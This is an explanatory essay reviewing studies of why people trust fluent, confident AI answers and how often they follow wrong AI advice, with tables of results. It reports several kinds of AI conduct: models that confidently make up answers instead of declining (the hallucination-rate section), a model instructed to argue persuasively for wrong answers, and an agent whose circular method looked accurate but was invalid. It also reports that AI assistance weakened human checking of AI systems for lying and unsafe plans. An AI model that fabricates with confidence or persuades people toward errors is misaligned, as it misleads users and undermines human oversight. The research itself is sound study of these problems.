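
Bluffing is hard for people to keep up. Someone who knows no tax law has to invent plausible details on the spot, keep them consistent and survive follow-up questions. Getting caught is embarrassing, and an adviser can lose clients over it, so many people would rather admit that they aren't sure. As a result, people who sound sure are more likely to know what they're talking about.

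A language model has learned from a huge amount of text how explanations of tax rules usually read, so it can write one just as easily for a rule that doesn't exist. Unlike a human adviser, it doesn't lose clients for getting a rule wrong.

Suppose a colleague is right half the time, and sounds sure when giving 80% of their right answers but only 20% of their wrong ones. A confident answer from this colleague has an 80% chance of being right. A chatbot might also be right half the time, but sound sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that one of its confident answers is right is

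(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

Someone who judges the chatbot by the standard that works for the colleague will trust its confident answers 29 points too much.

### The model's confidence and the user's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. It used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

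A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers therefore used the probability of the model's chosen answer (A, B, C or D) as its confidence. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers.

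The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
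| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The probabilities inside the models contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the users through the text.

Users also overestimated how likely the answers to the multiple-choice questions were to be right. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and compared each band's average estimate with its share of right answers. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 percentage points. The gap was almost the same whether or not people thought they knew the subject.

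The choice of questions may have exaggerated this gap. The researchers selected questions to get an even spread of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who expected a more ordinary mix would have overestimated the models' accuracy. The figures in the table are more reliable because they depend on how people ranked the answers, and a person who is too optimistic about every answer can still rank them correctly.

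The models' explanations may have been so unhelpful because each model had to justify an answer it had already chosen. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the most probable text to follow an answer is text that supports it. Another possible reason is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The study didn't test either idea.

### Longer explanations and more confident wording

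In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the explanations. They prompted the models to express one of three levels of confidence in the answer ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Each participant saw a mixture of all nine styles, and different people saw the same question in different styles, so differences between the questions can't explain the results.

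People were more confident in an answer when it was stated with more certainty. They were also more confident when its explanation was long rather than short, and least confident when it had none. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

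Length can also make human writing more persuasive. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive even when the reviews contained no more information.

The instruction to sound unsure also affected the content of the models' explanations. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Told to write that it wasn't sure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. People may therefore have lost confidence because of the worse reasons as well as the unsure tone.

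### When the wording matches the model's confidence

If people take a model's wording seriously, matching that wording to the model's actual confidence should help. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing the ratings from the second experiment. They kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a question where its confidence was low.

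In these cases, users' estimates were closer to the truth, and users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people in the first experiment who had read ordinary explanations. But their own final answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. The experiment gave them no better source to use when they doubted the AI, so knowing when to doubt it was of little use.

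Participants in the study saw wording that matched the model's confidence mixed with wording that didn't, so they had no reason to learn that "I am not sure" meant anything. A chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence might therefore help more than the filtered ratings suggest, but it would still mislead people whenever the model was confident and wrong.

### Readable but unfaithful translations

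A text can also be easy to read because it leaves out the difficult parts. Martindale and Carpuat reported earlier that people react strongly to clumsy machine translations but much less to fluent ones that get the meaning wrong. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can compare a fluent version with the original.

The 306 participants thought they were testing a program that translated English into Chinese and back again. Some read simple stories, and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences averaging 72 words. The researchers had prepared two versions of each "translation" in advance. One was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase written mainly to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher restored content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified. Participants saw the original and the result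 side by side, both in English.

| Text | Version | Overlap in wording with the original | Rated quality (1–7) | Trust in the program (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Readable | 38% | 5.27 | 6.70 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 71% | 5.85 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 14% | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations* | Faithful | 45% | 5.23 | 6.57 |

Paraphrasing reduces overlap in wording even when it keeps the meaning, but the faithful versions were also closer to the originals on two other automatic measures. For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher for quality (a standardised effect of .57) and trusted the program more (.40). For the *Meditations*, the effect on quality was .01, and the difference in trust was too small to be reliable.

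People may have found the *Meditations* too difficult to notice what was missing, or they may have noticed but thought that easier reading made up for it. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish between these explanations. The results suggest only that people may stop rewarding accuracy when the original is hard to follow. They don't show that people value readability more than accuracy, because in neither case did people prefer the less faithful version. Most users of a translator are in a worse position to judge accuracy, because they can't read one of the two languages.

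Mao and colleagues varied the cue but didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. They tested the readable versions in one period and the faithful versions in another, between August 2023 and February 2025, and public attitudes to AI may have changed in that time. But a general change in attitudes should have affected ratings of both kinds of text, and only the ratings for simple stories differed. The evidence that results differed between the two kinds of text is modest (p = .034), and the study used only two texts of each kind.

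Other findings from the study are only correlations. People who trusted the program's translations more were also more willing to enter personal information, although an accurate translation isn't evidence of how a company handles data. But the faithful versions of the stories, which people trusted more, didn't reliably make them more willing to share that information.

### Competence, warmth and empathy

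Dreyfuss and Raux compared a humanlike AI with a "black box", changing how the AI looked but not how often it succeeded. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instead changed a chatbot's replies. They instructed Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of certain traits while discussing a topic such as biology or relationship advice.

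For 58 people, the chatbot varied in competence and warmth. For another 57, it varied in cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Each person met all nine combinations of the two traits in their group and rated how much they trusted the chatbot after each one. Because each person's ratings were compared with one another, the results don't depend on who is generally more trusting.

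| Trait | Change in trust from minimal to medium (7-point scale) | Change from medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +0.34 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | −0.02 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Competence had by far the largest effect. The article reports a standardised effect of .72 for going from minimal to maximal competence, but the figure seems to rest on an unusual calculation. Dividing the 2.3-point difference by the typical variation in one person's ratings gives roughly 1.7. The same calculation gives about .45 for warmth and .5 for cognitive empathy.

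The large effect of competence on trust doesn't necessarily mean that users were mistaken. Gemini's instructions described competence as intelligence and skill as well as confidence, so it may have given better answers, more confident ones or both. Kadambi and colleagues didn't check the answers for accuracy. If the "minimal" chatbot's answers were worse, people were right to trust it less.

Warmth is a better test of a misleading cue, since friendliness has no obvious connection with getting biology right. Nearly all of its effect came from the step between minimal and medium warmth, and more warmth added almost no trust. Participants therefore seem to have penalized coldness more than they rewarded friendliness. The photographs had a similar effect on the good essay in Landy and Sigall's experiment. The participants were mostly students and had short conversations, and warmth could have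 a different effect over months of use.

Trust can also grow when people set out to test a chatbot. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people held 551 conversations with chatbots. Many asked trick questions to see whether the chatbot would fail. On average, people found it more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had noticed a problem. The researchers suggest that a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations reassured people. The rise in trust doesn't show which of these was responsible, and part of it may be reasonable, because handling several trick questions is some evidence of ability. However, the participants mostly looked for glaring faults, such as political favouritism or willingness to help with a crime, and these tests reveal little about subtler ones.

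### How often models guess

If a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts, users can learn something from getting an answer at all. Models differ greatly in how often they decline in such cases. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the company revised the questions in October 2026.

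The company calls the result the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 41%. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

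The rates in this table come from the test's results page and two Artificial Analysis articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
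| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

Two models may write in the same assured style even when one's answers deserve much more trust. For example, two models might each be able to correctly answer 50 questions out of 100. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 50 and declines the rest, it gives about 30 wrong answers, and 63% of all its answers are right. If the second guesses wrongly on only 4% of the other 50 and declines the rest, it gives 2 wrong answers, and 96% of all its answers are right.

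Real models also differ in how much they know. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, yet about 87% of the answers it gave were correct. A model that knew only 40% of the answers would need a hallucination rate of 10% to be as reliable when it answered, and it would leave over half the questions unanswered. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

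Rates have fallen for some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both on the older questions. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, but the questions have changed since, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

The formula also measures guessing only roughly, because it leaves out lucky guesses, which count as right answers, and includes errors from false facts that the model learned in training. The test covers only factual knowledge, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid guessing on other kinds of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest rates in the table, but it was much less dependable on Kelly and colleagues' simple vision questions.

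### How this differs from the halo effect

Trusting an answer because it is well written resembles the halo effect, but the misleading evidence is in the answer itself. The halo effect leads a user to trust the chatbot's meter reading because the chatbot wrote a good letter. A user who trusts the reading because it is stated in clear, confident prose would do so even without having seen the letter.

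Researchers test the effect of fluency by varying the wording of an answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did, rather than the AI's performance on an earlier task.

In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium raised ratings of its competence by 0.44 points, much as a warm manner improved students' opinion of the lecturer's accent. This is a halo effect, because one trait changed ratings of another, but the warmth was also part of the replies that people were judging.

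A user who judges each answer separately can avoid letting good letters raise their trust in the chatbot's meter readings, but may still believe a wrong reading because it sounds right. Judging the chatbot by its prose is sensible for the letter, since good prose is a large part of what the tenant asked for, but all that matters for the meter reading is whether the figure matches the dials.

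## How often do people follow AI where it is wrong?

In experiments that measured the effect of wrong AI advice, people who received it lost from about a sixth to two-thirds of the answers they would have got right alone. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because people also follow AI systems they have never seen succeed at anything.

### The consultant experiment

The best-known experiment on this question involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to the D3 Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which many newer models have since surpassed.

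The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training in writing prompts. About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. The others advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow.

The researchers chose the shoe task because GPT-4 did it well and the brand task because GPT-4 did it badly. For the brand task, consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that contained crucial details. Someone who gave GPT-4 the instructions and files without further guidance would get the wrong brand.

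| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

GPT-4 raised the quality of the shoe work by 30%, or 34% with training, and the consultants who had done worse on an earlier test gained the most. On the brand task, consultants using GPT-4 worked faster but were wrong more often. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the arguments written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading them would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

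Training helped consultants slightly on the shoe task but seems to have hurt their performance on the brand task. The brand-task difference between the trained and untrained GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = .08). Perhaps the training encouraged consultants to use GPT-4 more without teaching them where it would fail.

Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand. GPT-4 therefore led at least 14 of every 84 consultants who would have been right to choose wrongly, or about a sixth of them. Among consultants who were also given training, it was at least 24 in 84, or 29%. Most consultants in both groups still chose the right brand. These figures come from a single case that the researchers had adjusted until GPT-4 failed it, so they can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

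GPT-4 was good at one kind of consulting task in the experiment and bad at another, but no consultant did both. Those who trusted it about the brands hadn't just watched it design a shoe, so the experiment doesn't test whether seeing GPT-4 do well at one task creates a halo effect on another.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI would almost always be wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that usually made up an answer because online text rarely mentions such details.

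In the first experiment, people could ask the model the question live. In the next three, those who asked for advice saw a wrong answer that the researchers had recorded earlier. In the last one, the advice appeared without people asking for it. Some participants in the last three experiments also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

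| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

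People with access to AI almost never declined to answer. If they had used AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have given about as many right answers as people without it. Instead, they gave two-thirds fewer when no money was at stake, so they must have given up many right answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

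People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the third on 4.5 instead of 5.3. In the last two experiments, payment narrowed the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI by about a third. But under the payment rules, the average participant in the third experiment would still have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

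Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available makes people set a lower threshold for answering at all. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that people mistakenly believed the AI and their threshold may not have changed. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake put that chance at 74% on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed.

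The researchers also argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been picked to make the AI fail. In the researchers' own tests, GPT-5.5 and two other leading models of the time all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. People working alone got only 28% right, so someone used to such models had reason to expect a better answer from the AI than their own.

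### How an unchanged average can hide a loss

An AI that is wrong by design shows how much harm bad advice does, but most AI systems give a mix of good and bad advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI help on 3,957 questions that come up when checking AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. The 416 participants made 35,613 judgements. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

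With one kind of help, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short reason. They answered 61.7% of questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for people working alone. These similar overall scores don't show that the help had no effect.

Sonnet's help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the questions Sonnet got right on its own, but cut it from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong. The table converts these percentages into numbers of right answers.

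| Out of 1,000 questions | People alone | People with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

A gain of 48 and a loss of 56 nearly cancel out. In general, if *a* is the share of questions that the AI gets right,

change in overall accuracy = *a* × (change where the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (change where it is wrong)

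For Sonnet this is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points. If the AI had been right on 90% of questions and people had responded to it in the same way, the result would have been 0.9 × 7.3 − 0.1 × 16.1, a gain of 5 points. The AI's help would then look like a clear success, although people would be no better at catching its errors.

Following AI where it is wrong matters most when a person is there to catch errors. People working alone missed about 10% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, while those with help from Sonnet missed 19%. When Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller parts and filled in many of the answers, people missed 15%. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% with Gemini's help, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

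To discourage people from simply deferring to Sonnet, the researchers put its suggested answers in random order and hid which was its top answer. Even so, when the top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion did worse than if they had chosen at random. They picked the right one 11% of the time in one set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about people's preferences. Sonnet's wrong answers may have seemed plausible to people too, or the reasons for those answers may have been more convincing.

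The study can't establish that help caused these changes. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each kind of help separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed. They also judged Sonnet and Gemini by answers the models gave separately, with web search for some sets of questions. The assistants people used had no web search, so some of their advice was probably worse than those answers. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's help than without it.

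Other studies show AI help doesn't have to work this way. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt-collection lawsuits meet legal requirements. For three of the requirements, reviewers with the assistant made 47% to 62% fewer errors, and they worked faster. They also seemed no more likely to miss what they were looking for. The assistant supplied citations, which may have made its answers easier to check.

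The widest survey of such results is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while people and AI did relatively well together at creating things. Most of those experiments used systems older than today's chatbots. A more recent study, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), reports the result in its title for teams trying to reproduce social science findings.

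### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish using a tool to help one's own reasoning, as with a calculator, from adopting its answer with hardly any scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". To measure it, they gave people seven logic puzzles that suggest a wrong answer at first glance. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p.

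Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes an experiment in which some participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. People solved about 46% of the puzzles alone, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Participants opened the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed more than 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

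The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. If they opened it half the time, they followed it on about 40% of all the puzzles where it was wrong. Some of them would have made a mistake anyway. The drop from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm: wrong advice made people miss about a third of the puzzles they would have solved.

Even so, the difference between 90% and 80% is surprisingly small, since people can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with one addition. Those who had opened the chatbot still rejected only a fifth of its errors. In a later experiment, half of the participants could earn 20 cents and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, but the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped.

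People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored well on unfamiliar problems were less likely to. These are correlations, and people who are good at solving such problems would reject more wrong answers even if they trusted the AI as much as others did.

Something similar can happen in longer professional work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a task from a software company's hiring process. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left.

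Without intervention, the agent created a "likely to leave" label from some of the data, then used the same data to predict that label. This circular method produced a model that appeared to be over 90% accurate but was no help in identifying who would leave. Eleven of the 20 professionals submitted work with this flaw. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. Those with more data science expertise questioned the agent's work more often.

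Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but graders didn't rate their work more highly. With only 20 participants, the study is better evidence of how people miss such errors than of how often they do.

People who have their own opinion may be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. So experts who miss an AI's error don't always adopt it.

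### Does a good record make people follow wrong answers?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how often an AI was right in a series of conversations about science, logic and probability, then measured how often people followed its next answer. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

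In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. It then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the student had always answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Only some students learned the right answer after each question. Some saw a one-line hint stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer to the fifth question.

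| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, AI right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, AI right four times | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, AI wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

A good record clearly made students more likely to accept the AI's error, but only if they could see the record. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was small enough to be chance. The groups without feedback also provide the neutral baseline that Nisbett and Wilson's experiment lacked. If about 43% of students give up their answer when they know nothing of the AI's record, a good record raised that share by 24 percentage points and a bad one lowered it by 22. Each group had only 39 to 61 students, so the similar size of the two effects may be a coincidence.

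Students who learned that the AI had been right four times had good reason to follow it. Someone who starts with no idea of its accuracy should, by a standard rule, expect the next answer to be right with a probability of

(4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 83%

The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student was confident about all of them but right about only two. Judging by the feedback on those questions, students should have expected their own confident answers to be right half the time. Following the AI was the better bet, so the students who did so chose reasonably, even though the AI turned out to be wrong.

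It is harder to defend the 21% of students who followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row. By the same rule, its next answer had a 17% chance of being right, so these students could have done better by choosing whatever it argued against.

The results therefore show that earlier success leads people to accept later errors, but they don't establish that this is a halo effect. All five questions were of a similar kind, so the AI's record on the first four was relevant to the fifth. In a halo effect, the earlier success would be on a different kind of task, as in the experiments on carry-over from task to task.

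Opinion and behaviour also differed in an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which 128 students received no feedback. Afterwards, the students rated the AI that had always been right as making fewer errors than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two AIs had persuaded them almost equally often on the last question, 90% and 89% of the time. Both figures may be so high because the students had been unsure of their answers to that question.

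In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either an AI or another participant. The AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. This could reflect greater trust in AI, better arguments or both.

### What else could explain it?

When the AI was wrong, people missed some questions they would have got right alone. The table estimates what share they missed, which varies a good deal between experiments.

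| Experiment | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Consultants, GPT-4 | 16% |
| Consultants, GPT-4 and training | 29% |
| Logic puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | about 33% |
| Confident answers, conversation without feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 38–48% |
| Checking AI systems (Shi and colleagues) | 40–44% |
| Film details, no money at stake (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 67% |

These net losses come from very different settings, so their order shouldn't be taken too seriously. In every case people gave up right answers, and in most cases they had seen no earlier success in the experiment that could have created a halo. Marcoccia and colleagues never told participants which AI they were using. People may have brought a good opinion of AI from using it elsewhere. That opinion could be partly a halo, but these experiments can't separate a halo from a well-founded opinion.

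An alternative explanation is that people follow wrong advice to save effort. If so, they should follow it less when they are paid for accuracy. They did in the film experiments, though the sums were small and most of the loss remained. Saving effort may also explain why someone asks a chatbot instead of solving a puzzle, but it doesn't explain why students in Jones and colleagues' experiments abandoned answers they already had. They had answered every question before the AI gave its advice, so keeping an answer would have been easier than changing it.

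Another possible explanation is that people can't check the advice. Few participants could have remembered the colour of a cartoon turtle well enough to correct the AI, and the brand task took careful reading. But people could check the logic puzzles by reasoning, and they still accepted most of the errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback arrived after people had decided, so they couldn't use it to check the answer in front of them, only to judge how far to trust the next one. The lack of such feedback is a good explanation of why people keep trusting a bad adviser, but not of why they trusted it in the first place.

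Reasonable deference probably explains a large part of that initial trust. If a person expects to be right 28% of the time and an AI to be right more often, following the AI is the best policy, even though it will sometimes lead to errors. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can't test this, because it removes the cases where deferring would give the right answer. Researchers would have to vary how accurate the AI usually is, tell participants, and see whether they defer only when the AI is likely to be more accurate than they are. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

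Deference to the source can't be the only cause, though, because a source is equally reliable whether or not it gives reasons. Without feedback, a bare hint from the AI changed 16% to 19% of the students' confident answers, while a conversation changed 38% to 48%. More than half of the effect therefore depended on what the AI said to defend its answer. This fits the evidence that fluent and confident explanations persuade people even when the explanations are wrong.

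A halo effect could add to any of these losses, but it is probably small by comparison. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, an AI that did far better on one task raised people's expectations for the next by about 5 points. That was enough to change how often they relied on it by perhaps 2 points, many times less than the losses in the table.

A direct test of the halo effect would combine features that these experiments used separately. Tenants would first read their own gas meters and write down the figures, so they would have less reason to rely on a chatbot to save effort. They would then see the chatbot write either good or bad letters, and it would give both groups the same wrong meter reading with no argument for it. The researchers would also tell everyone how often the chatbot reads meters correctly, so that the letters add no useful information. If the tenants who had seen good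 letters were still more likely to replace their own reading with the wrong one, the halo effect would be the best remaining explanation.

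## When does one visible failure make people reject an AI that is good overall?

After seeing a good AI fail, people are most likely to reject it if they could do the job themselves. In the best-known experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts often bet on their own less accurate forecasts, even when they had seen the model outperform them. However, these people had seen the model make many errors rather than one. A single failure can also lower trust, especially when it is serious and comes last, and distrust of a faulty system can spread to reliable ones used alongside it.

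### Betting on the worse forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants saw facts from real students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each student had been compared with classmates, on a scale of 0 to 100. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same outcome.

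Participants were in four equal groups. In a practice stage, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, one made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, one saw both their own results and the model's, and one skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 points of the truth.

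People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that people who had seen both the model's results and their own were roughly 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had seen only their own or none. Yet the model was more accurate in the practice stage, missing by an average of 23 points compared with 27 for people.

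The effect was smaller in other versions. It was about 15 points when 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It was about 25 points when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, the model did better in 83% of cases where participants saw both sets of results. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it forecast, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

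People's estimates in the business school study were still too high after they had seen the errors, so rejecting the AI is not clearly a sign of under-trust.

| Forecasts within 5 points of the truth | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no results | 47% | 37% |
| Expected by people who had seen both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

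Seeing the results made people's estimates more accurate. On average, those who had seen both sets of results correctly ranked the model above themselves. They made their mistake when choosing which to bet on. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it.

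Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistakes. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point on a five-point scale, while seeing their own results barely changed their confidence in themselves. But their estimates of accuracy fell more evenly. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. Seeing forecasts cut both estimates roughly in half, though both remained far above the true figures of 6 and 2.

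Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If so, a person's past errors matter less, because the person may not repeat them. But people had little chance to improve in this experiment, since nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Participants made numerical estimates, received advice and could then revise their answers. They gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

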